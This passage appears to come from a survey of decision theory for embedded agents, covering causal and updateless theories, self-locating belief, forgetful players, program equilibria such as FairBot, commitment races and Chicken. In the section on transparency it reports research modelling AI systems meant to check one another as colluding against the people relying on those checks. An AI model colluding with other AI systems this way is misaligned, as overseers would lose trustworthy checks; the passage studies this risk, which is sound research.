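| How the other party's probabilities vary with yours | Who you might be | Can CDT endorse the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| As if it looked at a fixed number of your acts | One of that many simulations | Yes |
| Continuously | One of ever more simulations, in a series of closer approximations | Yes, in the limit |
| Smoothly enough to have a slope everywhere | One of several simulations, which may differ with your policy | Yes |
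| Smoothly enough to have a slope everywhere | The other party itself | Yes |
| With sudden jumps | Anyone, within two modest limits | Not always |

The first condition is fairly strict. For example, someone who cooperates with probability 4*p*(1 − *p*) can't be working from a fixed number of your acts. She is certain to defect if you always do the same thing, so she must defect whenever all the acts in her sample match. But they might all match even if you are equally likely to cooperate or defect, and in that case she is supposed to be certain to cooperate.

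The approach in the fourth row of the table, which Cooper and colleagues call "Generalised Generalised Thirding", does not use simulations. The more strongly a party's behaviour responds to small changes in yours, the more credence you give to being that party. They apply this to a second version of the twins' dilemma, in which Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random one time in five, and Theodora is as likely to cooperate on both occasions as the drugged Dorothea is to cooperate once. Dorothea's best policy is always to try to cooperate. On one permissible set of weights, she gives a credence of 5/6 to being Theodora and 1/6 to being herself. Cooperating gains her 0.6 if she is Theodora and costs her 2 if she is Dorothea, so her expected gain is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6.

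It is hard to regard the 5/6 as a belief, because infinitely many other sets of weights would work as well and she didn't arrive at this one by looking for evidence about who she is. Such evidence might even stop her from cooperating. If the twins wear shoes of different colours, Dorothea can see that she isn't Theodora, and under CDT she should then defect. Cooper and colleagues therefore don't require agents to rule out being someone who sees something different. This is easier to accept if Theodora is running simulations of Dorothea, since the simulations could include Dorothea's shoes. Either way, Dorothea has to care about Dorothea's prison sentence even if she is somebody else. The theorems assume this throughout, because they assign a single value to each final outcome, whoever the agent turns out to be.

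The last row of the table covers cases such as one where a predictor treats someone certain to take one box very differently from someone who is only almost certain. For some problems with jumps like this, no theory of self-location that meets two conditions gets CDT to endorse the best policy. The first condition is that the theory gives some credence to being an exact copy of you whenever one might exist, with your choice making that copy's matching act more likely. The second is that it gives no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of arising.

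CDT can also fail if you and your simulation can't randomise separately. Suppose you can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. The predictor simulates you and puts $3 in the box the simulation doesn't take, or in a box picked at random if it takes neither. If you and the simulation toss separate coins, you should pick a box at random, because you will find the $3 half the time and gain 50 cents on average. If you always do the same thing as the simulation, any box you take will be empty, so the best policy is to take neither. But whatever a CDT agent believes about the simulation's choice, she thinks at least one box has at least a 50% chance of holding the $3, so she will pay $1 for that box unless she is certain that she is the simulation.

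### What games with forgetful players add

Later work on games with imperfect recall, in which players forget things they once knew, has mostly studied how hard it is to find a good policy. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) includes a proof that it is NP-complete to tell whether any policy reaches a given value or all of them fall short by some small margin. Nobody knows a fast method for solving every problem of that kind, and most computer scientists think there isn't one. The paper therefore uses the weaker test and looks for policies that CDT can endorse, which are easier for algorithms to find. Such a policy may be far from the best, as Dorothea's 36% shows.

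With several players, a stable set of best policies may not exist. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a penalty taker who picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and has to pick again before kicking. She scores only if both picks match and the goalkeeper dives the other way. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper will dive there. If she picks at random each time, her two picks often clash, and she would do better to settle on a side. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extended Piccione and Rubinstein's approach to games like this and proved that an equilibrium always exists if players reconsider only one choice at a time. Tewolde and colleagues also mention a practical case close to the simulation argument, in which developers may test an AI agent in simulation before they deploy it, and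 the agent then has to act in the real world without knowing what it did in the test.

In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025), someone receives a series of offers but can't remember how many she has already had. The equilibria are the same whether she decides when an offer arrives or commits to a policy beforehand. An economist can therefore work out what she will do without asking what she believes about the date, so perhaps a theory of choice doesn't need self-locating beliefs.

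### Beliefs or preferences?

UDT doesn't need probabilities for which copy you are. In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, the agent finds all her copies that face the same decision and picks the act that would give the best total, weighted by her prior, if they all performed it. Sleeping Beauty therefore doesn't have to ask which day it is, and the absent-minded driver follows the plan he made at the bar.

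Halfers and thirders then no longer disagree about what is likely. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it leaves you as you are, and on tails it makes a second copy of you. Everyone who walks out can pay *x* dollars for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If you care about the total amount your copies gain, a policy of buying is worth

0.5 × 2(1 − *x*) − 0.5*x* = 1 − 1.5*x*

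You will pay up to 67 cents, as a thirder would. If you care about the average amount per copy, buying is worth

0.5(1 − *x*) − 0.5*x* = 0.5 − *x*

and you will pay up to 50 cents, as a halfer would. Two people who bet differently here can agree about the coin, the machine and the number of copies. They want different things.

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai questions where such preferences would come from. Few people have a view about whether to maximise the total or the average wealth of their copies. Someone who did prefer the total might explain that she is more likely to find herself in a world with more copies, which is the thirder's belief again.

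UDT has a good answer in Beauty's own case. She has the same bank account at both wakings, so she cares about the total and will bet like a thirder without a special theory of belief. But this explains only her bets. If she has no money at stake and is about to look at a calendar, she can still wonder how surprised she should be to see Tuesday, and her preferences about money don't settle that.

### Wanting things for "me"

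Preferences that refer to the person who has them cause a further difficulty. Suppose Ann wants money for "me", and a machine will copy her tomorrow. Both of the resulting people will still want money for "me", but the word will refer to a different person for each of them, so they will want different things even though neither has changed her mind. If Ann had wanted a bridge built instead, both would want the same bridge.

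After the copying, a coin toss gives one of them a button that pays her $100 and takes $1,000 from the other. Whoever has the button will press it. She knows that she is the one who has it, so she gains nothing by holding back. Today, though, Ann doesn't know which of the two will get it. If she cares equally about both, she expects each to lose $450 on average:

0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $1,000 = −$450

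If she could edit her desires before the copying, she would therefore replace "money for me" with something like "money for everyone who comes from Ann". Her original desire gives her a reason to get rid of it, which is what Dai means when he says such values are not reflectively consistent.

The argument assumes that Ann cares about both future people. If she thinks that only the one who keeps her present body will be her, she may be content to let the other lose out. Timing also matters, because once the machine has made the copies, neither has a selfish reason to start caring about the other. The one with the button would rather keep her desires as they are, or extend them only to copies later made from her. So reflection leads a selfish agent to care about whoever might still turn out to be her at the time she reflects, which means that it doesn't lead every selfish agent to the same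 unselfish values.

UDT's agents avoid the difficulty because they assign value to complete histories of the world, and a history doesn't specify which person in it is "me". Ann could use UDT to decide what to do if she had replaced her desires with impersonal ones, but Ann, holding the button, hasn't replaced them and has no reason of her own to do so.

The simulation argument depends on a similar exchange. A causalist who reflects on her desires before the prediction expects to be the person outside the simulation, so she would want any simulation of her to care about that person's money. She could take one box for that reason. If she first reflects on her desires in front of the boxes, she may already be the simulation, with no selfish reason to care who gets the million.

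## Agents that predict each other

The predictor in Newcomb's problem has no stake in the outcome and isn't trying to influence you, so you can treat her prediction as a fixed response to whatever you are going to do. This no longer works if she has a stake too and you can predict her as well as she can predict you. The best act for each of you then depends on what the other does, and each of you may change your plans because of what you expect the other to foresee. Work on reflective oracles shows that agents like this can have consistent beliefs about each other. But often several sets of beliefs are consistent, and the agents may prefer different ones.

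### Programs that read each other

One way to study mutual prediction is to have each player submit a program that reads the other players' programs and then acts for her. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a set of programs, one per player, such that no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs.

Take a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs to you:

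| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| You defect | 3 | 1 |

CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. If you replaced yours with any other program, the remaining CliqueBot would defect and you would get at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium. But the equilibrium is fragile. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that if somebody from another community writes a slightly different CliqueBot, the two versions will defect against each other.

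FairBot bases its choice on what the other program does instead of how it is written. It searches for a proof, in a system such as Peano arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Barász, Christiano and four colleagues proved in 2014 that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a short version of the proof, which relies on Löb's theorem.

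1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. Each FairBot then finds a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates, and P is true.
3. This reasoning uses only the text of the two programs, so Peano arithmetic can prove that if P has a proof, P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem also led the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the smaller bill, but that agent relied on a proof about an act it didn't perform. FairBot relies on a proof about what the other program does. So if Peano arithmetic proves only truths about these programs, FairBot can't be exploited, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

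None of this requires you to take one box. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) points out that a CDT agent can submit FairBot too, because the other program reads hers and responds to it, which is ordinary causation. She defects only if she has to choose an act directly and can't make it conditional on what the other player does.

A real program can't search forever. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that two FairBots that only check proofs up to a length limit will still cooperate if the limit is high enough. How high it must be is an open problem, and Levine suggests that mathematicians start by tabulating the smallest limit that works for particular pairs of programs.

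Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, formalized a theory of these bounded programs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They also settled what happens when a bounded FairBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. They used a transposition argument. Such an argument could work by swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout, which turns each program into the other. Suppose a short enough proof showed that CupodBot cooperates. FairBot would find it and cooperate. But swapping the words in that proof would give an equally short proof that FairBot defects, which would be false. So no such proof exists, and FairBot defects. For the same reason, CupodBot can't prove that FairBot will defect, so it cooperates and gets 0, while FairBot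 gets 3. FairBot would have cooperated if it could have proved that CupodBot would cooperate.

### Running the other program

We may be unable to prove anything useful about a large neural network, but we can still run it to see what it does. The program εGroundedFairBot cooperates with a small probability ε without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and copies its move. When two of these programs play each other, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without running a simulation, and every earlier program in the chain copies that move.

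εGroundedFairBot cooperates outright with probability ε, so a program that always defects can sometimes exploit it. That program gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. This is less than the 2 it could get by cooperating, as long as ε is below one half.

The method fails with three players. Each program has two others to simulate, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, and if ε is small the simulations multiply without end. Simulating one of the others at random doesn't always help. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, each of three players gets 6 if all cooperate. If only the second player defects, she gets 11 and the others get 3. To bring her below 6, the first player must fine her and the third must defect, which leaves her with 5. But if the first player simulates only the second and sees her defect, he can't tell whether she is cheating or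 punishing the third player for cheating, so he doesn't know whom to fine.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to work out which round of an imaginary repeated game it is in. It then simulates all the programs in the earlier rounds, by passing them a shortened sequence, and responds to what they did. The process ends because each simulation is of an earlier round.

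Cooper and colleagues compare their results with Tennenholtz's theorem that program equilibria can achieve any payoffs that the players could produce by acting independently and that give each player at least her *minimax* payoff, the most she could get if the others did their best to limit her payoff. Tennenholtz's proof used fragile programs like CliqueBot. With shared random numbers, simulation can achieve essentially all of these payoffs, as long as each player gets strictly more than her minimax. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, no simulation-based programs can achieve all of these payoffs in every game. Their type of program still can in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's act, as in the three-player example.

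### What transparency makes worse

Cooperation between programs can be bad for everyone else. Duclaux and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma to model AI systems that are supposed to check or argue against one another. Mutual cooperation in this game represents collusion against the people relying on those checks. The programs have only partial information about each other, such as which company made them. If a program learns nothing about the other player, the game is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In their experiments, more information increased both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged when more successful programs spread through a population. Levine also warns that programs that can read each other may collude in ways humans can't detect.

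Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replace proofs with gradual learning. Each player has a number, θ, and cooperates with probability

σ(θ for you + γ × θ for the other player)

where σ converts any number into a probability. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number. Each player keeps adjusting her own number in whatever direction raises her own payoff.

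In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating always costs you 1 and gives the other player 2. Suppose both players cooperate half the time. If you raise your number slightly, you become more likely to cooperate, which costs you 1 for each unit of extra probability. The other player also becomes more likely to cooperate, by γ times as much, which gains you 2γ. You therefore learn to cooperate if γ is above 0.5. This agrees with the general formula that Todorov and colleagues prove, where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for exploiting someone and S for being the victim:

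γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S) = (3 + 1 − 2 − 0) / (2 + 3 − 1 − 0) = 0.5

The formula describes only which way learning starts to move from that midpoint. More importantly, the result depends mostly on the coupling, which neither player chooses in the basic model. A player who already knows that the other will follow her lead has an obvious reason to cooperate. When Todorov and colleagues had neural networks learn the coupling as well, networks that started above the threshold reached high payoffs, but networks that started with no coupling didn't reliably learn it. So selfish learners may fail to become responsive enough to each other even when they would all benefit.

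### Cooperation on whose terms?

Two programs that always defect are still a program equilibrium, since neither player gains by changing only her own program. Many unequal bargains are equilibria too. Suppose Ann's program always cooperates and Bob's cooperates 60% of the time. Ann averages 1.2 and Bob 2.4. Both averages are higher than the 1 each player gets from mutual defection, so programs that defect against any program that departs from the bargain can sustain it.

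Proof can help players carry out a bargain, but they still have to settle on the same one. Suppose Ann's program will always cooperate if it can prove that Bob's will always cooperate. Bob's will cooperate 60% of the time if it can prove that Ann's will always cooperate. Each program defects if it can't find its proof. Ann's can't, because Bob's never cooperates more than 60% of the time, so Ann's defects, and so does Bob's. Each player gets 1, though both would have got more under either bargain. The two FairBots cooperated because proving a single sentence was enough for both, and no such sentence exists here.

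DiGiovanni distinguishes *collective action problems*, in which everyone wants the same alternative and needs a way to reach it, from *bargaining problems*, in which they want different ones. Making cooperation conditional on other people's cooperation solves the former. The usual example of the latter is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Its payoffs can be those of the prisoner's dilemma with the two lowest swapped:

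| | The other driver swerves | The other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 2 | 1 |
| You go straight | 3 | 0 |

In the game of Chicken, a version of FairBot that swerves if it can prove the other driver will swerve gets a payoff of 2 against a copy of itself. But a program that always goes straight and one that always swerves are also in equilibrium, with payoffs of 3 and 1. The driver who swerves can't do better by changing her program, because she would crash if she went straight. Each driver would prefer to be the one who goes straight, and the definition of program equilibrium does not determine which one does.

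### Racing to commit

You can win at Chicken by throwing your steering wheel out of the window while the other driver is watching. Her best response is then to swerve, which gives you a payoff of 3. But she could do the same to you, so each of you wants to go first. Kokotajlo (2019) calls this a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem*.

If both drivers commit before seeing what the other has done, they may crash. Let *s* be a driver's credence that the other will swerve. Going straight is worth 3*s* and swerving is worth 2*s* + (1 − *s*), or 1 + *s*, so going straight is better when *s* is above 50%. If each driver is 60% confident that the other will swerve, each expects 1.8 from going straight and 1.6 from swerving. Both throw out their steering wheels and get 0, even though each calculated correctly.

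Kokotajlo stresses that who commits "first" depends on what each side has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time, and you can learn about someone just by thinking. If you work out that the other driver will go straight, you are in the same position as if you had seen her steering wheel fly out of the window, and your best response is to swerve. If she can foresee that you will work this out and give in, she has a reason to go straight. You might therefore do better to commit before thinking about her at all, and the race is then over which facts each side computes before it commits.

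The same difficulty can arise with an ordinary predictor. A discussion of *Another attempt to explain UDT* lists as an open problem a version of Newcomb's problem in which you have far more computing power than the predictor. You can simulate her to find out what she predicted, and then taking both boxes gets you another $1,000 whatever the prediction was. She can't simulate you, but she can work out that you will do this, so she leaves the opaque box empty. You would have ended up with more money if you had been unable to run the simulation or had ignored its result.

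Even agents who only want to protect themselves can get into a race. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two artificial agents each think about game theory for a while and then bind themselves to punish anyone who tries to bully them. One thinks the Nash bargaining solution gives fair shares, and the other prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a rival formula for dividing gains. When they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they go to war.

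Kokotajlo argues that an agent may commit before it is clever enough to see this coming and think for longer, because the pressure to commit is there from the start, when the agent knows least. All the agents would benefit if everyone waited, but each can gain by not waiting. He isn't certain that this will be a serious problem in practice. He once resolved to be updateless himself, and is now glad that he wasn't able to commit to anything at the time.

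### Soto's pessimism and the replies

An updateless agent seems well placed to avoid rash commitments, since it can do whatever a wiser version of its earlier self would have committed to. DiGiovanni grants that this may prevent mistakes that come from overlooking something. But if two updateless agents both refuse to let their demands depend on what the other demands, they are again playing a game of Chicken in which both choose at once. Their priors may also differ, so each may expect the other to swerve.

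Martín Soto sees the same trade-off here as with the digit of pi. An agent that responds to what it learns about others can avoid a crash, but the others can exploit its willingness to give way. An agent that refuses to respond can't be pressured into giving way, but it is betting heavily on beliefs it formed early. He therefore thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligent agents would settle on the same degree of updatelessness, or find it easy to avoid commitment races. Greater intelligence may not help, because the other players would be more intelligent too, just as getting better at Go doesn't make it easier to beat a copy of yourself.

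Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and then respond as its past self would have wanted. He argued that learning something could leave it worse off only if another agent punished it for learning, and that the punisher shouldn't be able to gain from that. Soto agreed that such an agent can learn whatever it likes, but argued that it still has to decide in advance whether its actions will depend on what it learns about the other players. Agents with different priors may make incompatible decisions about this.

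Another reply is that you shouldn't always swerve for someone who has committed to going straight. If you go straight with a probability of just over a third, the bully's average payoff drops below the 2 he would have got by agreeing that you both swerve. Deterring him this way lowers your own average from 1 to about 0.67. This works if he chooses his policy in response to yours. DiGiovanni doubts you can count on that, because you have refused to choose your policy in response to his, and he may likewise refuse to respond to yours.

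Yudkowsky has also proposed a way to limit the damage when people disagree about what is fair. You start with the division you consider fair, say 100 for each side. If the other side won't accept it, you offer divisions that are worse for both of you, and slightly more so for you, such as 98 for you and 99 for them, then 96 and 98, and so on. They do the same from their own starting point. You will usually meet at something better than a fight, and neither side gains by exaggerating its idea of fairness. DiGiovanni objects that someone who expects you to back down anyway may refuse to take part. They would rather keep you afraid of a fight, because making disagreement less harmful gives you less reason to moderate your demands.

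One commenter pointed out that agents can make themselves hard to predict by using random numbers or very complicated calculations. This may protect them from someone who wants to exploit their next move, but it doesn't help them win at Chicken, where a commitment is useful only if the other driver knows about it. Another commenter concluded that decision theorists should stop trying to reduce games with several players to single-player problems. Soto agreed that the obstacle seems fundamental, though he thinks practical measures could make it much less serious. All these proposals work much better if the players already share an idea of fairness or have similar expectations about each other, and a theory of how one agent should choose provides neither.

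### A few defectors among cooperators

The mixed population on Wei Dai's list raises a different problem, because agents who cooperate do worse than agents who defect. Suppose 90% of a large population are UDT agents and 10% are CDT agents. Everyone knows these proportions, but nobody can tell who is who. Random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 used above. The CDT agents always defect, and the UDT agents all make the same choice.

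If the UDT agents cooperate, the averages are

CDT agents: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8

UDT agents: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

The CDT agents score one point more than the UDT agents. But if one UDT agent defected, all of them would, and each would get 1. The UDT agents therefore do best to cooperate as long as CDT agents make up less than half the population.

This is awkward for anyone who recommends UDT or FDT on the grounds that its followers do best. A CDT agent in this population who became a UDT agent would lower her average from 2.8 to 1.8. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) tests whether FDT's followers do best by having FDT compete against other theories.

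Some people reply that the CDT agents benefit from being an unrecognised minority, not from their decision theory. Suppose everyone is a UDT agent, with 10% in red rooms and the rest in blue ones. If the red-room agents defected while the others cooperated, they would also average 2.8. But they would do this only if they had known their colour from the start. An agent choosing a policy before learning her colour would plan to cooperate, because she would expect 2 if everyone cooperated and only 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.9 if red-room agents defected. And as Dai points out, CDT agents would still defect if they were in the majority, so a minority of UDT agents would gain no advantage over them.

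If the UDT agents defected, they might deter people from choosing CDT, but they wouldn't affect agents who use CDT because of a random mutation. If agents had offspring in proportion to their payoffs, the share of CDT agents would rise from 10% to about 15% in one generation and pass 50% in the fifth. The remaining UDT agents would then defect as well, and everyone would get a payoff of 1.

The defectors' advantage also depends on nobody being able to tell the agents apart. If each agent could read the other's program, and the 90% used FairBot while the 10% always defected, the FairBots would average 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 and the defectors would get 1. A CDT agent who knew this would submit FairBot.

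Vanessa Kosoy argues that no theory can do best against every opponent. Her example is a game of Chicken against a rock that always goes straight. An agent following any sensible theory will swerve, so the rock gets 3 with the payoffs above. But if two agents following the same theory play each other in the same circumstances, they must do equally well on average, and they can't both average more than 2. So the rock does better against an agent following that theory than a second such agent would, though few people would conclude that we should imitate the rock.

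A defender of UDT can compare whole populations instead. If everyone followed UDT, everyone would get 2, and if everyone followed CDT, everyone would get 1. Sjölander's policymaker would make this comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* draws a similar distinction when it says the dilemma illustrates a conflict between individual and group rationality. But a causalist already accepts that a group of cooperators does better than a group of defectors, and denies that this gives any one person a reason to cooperate.

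DiGiovanni, who is sympathetic to one-boxing, reluctantly came to accept that no clear selection pressure favours it. Agents who take one box don't reliably end up with more resources, since a CDT agent can often commit in advance to whichever policy would leave it better off. He also knows of no objective standard that favours one-boxing without already assuming that one-boxing is right.

In Dai's population, each side can claim to do best by its own standard. A CDT agent thinks nobody else would change theories if she did, so she expects switching to lower her payoff from 2.8 to 1.8. A UDT agent thinks the others like her would also defect if she did, so she expects defecting to lower her payoff from 1.8 to 1. Whether an agent would do better by switching depends on who else would switch with her, which is part of what the two theories disagree about.

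## One problem or several

Wei Dai listed seven open problems where people had once seen only one, and Vanessa Kosoy replied that all seven reduce to two questions in her own research. Whether she is right depends on what makes two problems "the same". This could mean any of three things:

- Two problems have *the same structure* if you can turn one into the other by relabelling its parts.
- They have *a common source* if they arise from the same limitation or the same false assumption.
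- Problem A *reduces* to problem B if any solution to B would give you a solution to A.

Problems with a common source may still need separate solutions. If one problem reduces to another, a single solution can solve both, but the reduction may hold in only one direction. For example, a theory of logical counterfactuals would tell the five-and-ten agent what it would get by taking the $10. Exploration also leads that agent to the $10, but it doesn't provide a theory of logical counterfactuals.

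### Lewis's prisoners

Lewis (1979) makes the best-known claim of shared structure in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. He describes two prisoners who can each take a transparent box containing $1,000. A prisoner who leaves her box gets no reward for leaving it, but her partner receives $1,000,000 in an opaque box.

| Lewis's prisoner's dilemma | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|
| You can take $1,000 or leave it. | You can take $1,000 or leave it. |
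| You may also get $1,000,000, but nothing you do now affects whether you will. | You may also get $1,000,000, but nothing you do now affects whether you will. |
| You get the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves her $1,000. | You get the million if and only if the predictor foresaw that you would leave your $1,000. |

Only the last row differs. Lewis argues that this difference doesn't matter, because a predictor could work by watching a replica of you make the same choice, and the other prisoner can serve as the replica. The replica doesn't have to be very accurate, since one-boxers and two-boxers disagree even about a predictor who does little better than chance.

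José Luis Bermúdez objects that if the prisoners are nearly certain to choose alike, each can rule out the outcomes in which only one of them takes the $1,000, so they no longer face a genuine prisoner's dilemma. But expected utility can conflict with dominance even when the prisoners are much less likely to choose alike. If the other prisoner is 60% likely to do whatever you do, all four outcomes are still possible, but leaving the $1,000 has an expected value of $600,000 and taking it has an expected value of 0.4 × $1,001,000 + 0.6 × $1,000 = $401,000.

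Bermúdez has another, stronger objection, which is that the prisoner's choice is strategic and the choice in Newcomb's problem is not. The other prisoner has a million of her own at stake and is trying to work out what you will do, whereas the predictor wants nothing. Each prisoner's calculation is the same as in Newcomb's problem, and that may be all Lewis needs. But Newcomb's problem can't be used to study how two agents with different aims settle on an outcome, because only one person in it is trying to get anything.

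Whether two problems are the same also depends on what you count as their structure. Gibbard and Harper treated the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem as alike, but followers of functional decision theory (FDT) treat them as different. So people who disagree about decision theory may also disagree about which problems are the same.

### From the mugger to a thousand copies

Counterfactual mugging seems to be about ignoring what you know, but it can be turned into a problem about copies. The mugger gives you $10,000 on heads if you would have paid her $100 on tails, and she asks for the $100 only on tails. The argument goes as follows:

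1. To predict what you would do on tails, the mugger could ask a copy of you who believes the coin landed tails. You and the copy are then both deciding whether to accept a gamble that costs $100 on tails and pays $10,000 on heads.
2. Now suppose that a thousand copies of you sit in numbered rooms and share a bank account. After tails, the mugger gives green marbles to 999 of them, picked at random. After heads, she gives a marble to only one. Each copy with a marble may accept the gamble, and if any of them does, the account takes it once.
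3. As the number of copies grows, with one copy going without a marble after tails and only one getting a marble after heads, a marble becomes ever stronger evidence of tails. In the limit it makes tails certain, as the mugger's request does.

Suppose you are in room 37 and you get a marble. Before the toss, a policy of accepting was worth $4,950, as it is in the original problem. But you were 999 times as likely to get a marble after tails, so you are now 99.9% confident of tails. If you and the others accept, you expect the account to gain

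0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90

The best plan and your updated beliefs therefore conflict, as they do with the mugger, even though a real copy might still win the $10,000. (With ten copies, nine of whom get marbles after tails, the expected gain is $910 and there is no conflict.)

*SUDT*, which sets out a simplified version of updateless decision theory (UDT), makes a similar comparison using a puzzle by a LessWrong user called Psy-Kosh. A million people sit in separate rooms while someone tosses a coin that lands heads one time in a thousand. After heads, everyone is asked to respond, and all must say "heads" to save humanity. After tails, only one person, picked at random, is asked, and that person must say "tails". If you are asked, you should be about 99.9% confident that the coin landed heads. But if everyone plans to say "heads", humanity is saved only one time in a thousand,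 compared with 999 times if everyone plans to say "tails". *SUDT* calls this the "probably counterfactual mugging" and recommends saying "tails".

If you would accept the gamble in room 37 but refuse the mugger, you need a reason for the difference. One possible reason is that the mugger's case involves certainty, since nobody is left who might win. An agent who updates refuses in both cases, so she doesn't need this distinction. The argument therefore gives a reason to treat the two problems alike, but it doesn't establish whether to accept or refuse.

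The argument also depends on the shared bank account. As a commenter on *SUDT* points out, someone who cares only about the world she is actually in will say "heads" in the coin problem, where UDT would recommend "tails". The reply there is that your values are part of the problem's setup, and UDT doesn't specify them. The argument also doesn't extend easily to the mugger who uses a digit of pi. Once you have calculated that the digit is odd, no copy anywhere could correctly have found it to be even.

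### Four claims of unity

Demski and Garrabrant claim that the problems have a common source. They list four ways in which an embedded agent differs from the agents of standard theory. It has no well-defined channels for input and output, it is smaller than its world, it can reason about and improve itself, and it is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. These differences are closely connected. For example, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which leaves no clean boundary between what the agent does and what happens elsewhere. From these differences they derive four research areas, which they call "different subproblems of the same unified concept". One is decision theory. The others are about how an agent can model a world larger than itself, trust a more intelligent successor, and keep its own parts from working against it.

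Applied to the problems of decision theory, the argument is:

1. Standard theories of choice treat the agent as standing outside its world.
2. Real agents are inside their worlds.
3. The open problems arise because of this difference.
4. So the open problems have a common source.

The third premise fits the five-and-ten problem, AIXI's trouble with a second AIXI, and the twins. It fits the absent-minded driver and Chicken less well. Alexei, who stands outside his video game, could face the driver's choice if he forgot how many exits he had passed. Chicken was a problem for ordinary game theory, whose players don't have to model themselves as part of the world.

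A more specific claim is that all the problems arise from having to suppose an act that won't occur. To choose, you have to compare the act you will perform with acts you won't, and the usual ways of valuing those acts fail. This explains what goes wrong in the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge, why FDT needs logical counterfactuals, and why causalists have trouble with determinism. But it doesn't explain Death in Damascus, where everyone knows what would have happened if the traveller had gone to the other city. It also doesn't explain the disagreement over paying the mugger after tails, which is about whether heads should still count. Nobody needs a theory of counterfactuals to know that paying costs $100.

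A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* doubts that even the five-and-ten problem is very deep. The commenter thinks it arises only because people use the "if" of logic in place of the "if" of counterfactuals so that they can reuse systems for finding proofs, and that such a specific bug shouldn't be particularly hard to avoid. This may be right about the spurious proof, but it doesn't cover the agent that always goes left because it thinks only a damaged version of itself would go right, since that agent uses probabilities instead of proofs.

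Not all of these problems come from a failure of realizability, and Demski and Garrabrant don't claim that they do. The five-and-ten agent is a counterexample, because its model leaves nothing out. Restoring realizability with reflective oracles doesn't settle everything either, since two agents that have them may still either cooperate or defect.

Garrabrant suggests in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* that the disputes along his three axes might disappear for an ideal reasoner. On this view, which he says he partially holds, an ideal reasoner would think of itself as an algorithm, use conditional probabilities and be updateless, and the alternatives are tools that help less ideal agents get approximately the right answer. He doesn't dismiss them as hacks, because falling short of the ideal is part of being embedded, and an agent that naively pretends to be ideal can cause a catastrophe.

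Demski uses the name "Scott's Paradox" for the idea that the correct theory for an ideal agent can be bad advice for a real one. He expects better concepts to dissolve the paradox. He also asks whether a real agent has a prior from which it could be updateless, or just a "sequence of semi-coherent belief states".

"Ideal" is hard to define here. The EDT agent in Troll Bridge is certain of everything it can prove, which would usually count as ideal, but it refuses to cross because of this certainty. Ideal reasoners could also have different priors or want different things, and two of them could still crash in a game of Chicken.

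### What each partial solution solves

If the problems were all one problem, progress on any of them should help with the others. The table compares four partial solutions. In it, paying the mugger counts as solving the mugging problem and cooperating counts as solving the prisoner's dilemma, although a causal decision theorist would accept neither as a solution.

| Problem | Exploration | Reflective oracles | Choosing a policy | Proofs about other programs |
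|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five dollars or ten | Solved over many rounds | Not solved | Not solved | Not solved |
| Having hypotheses that include agents like you | Not solved | Solved, with unlimited computing power | Not solved | Not solved |
| Counterfactual mugging with a coin | Not solved | Not solved | Solved | Not solved |
| Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi | Not solved | Not solved | Solved only if the prior leaves the digit open | Not solved |
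| Prisoner's dilemma between similar agents | Not solved | Cooperation possible but not guaranteed | Not solved | Solved if each can read the other's program |
| Chicken | Not solved | Not solved | Not solved | Not solved |

Each method completely solves at most one problem, and none solves Chicken. Choosing a policy doesn't help in the five-and-ten problem because the agent observes nothing before it acts, so its policy is just an act. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that chooses a policy still has to work out whether the other player's choice depends on its own.

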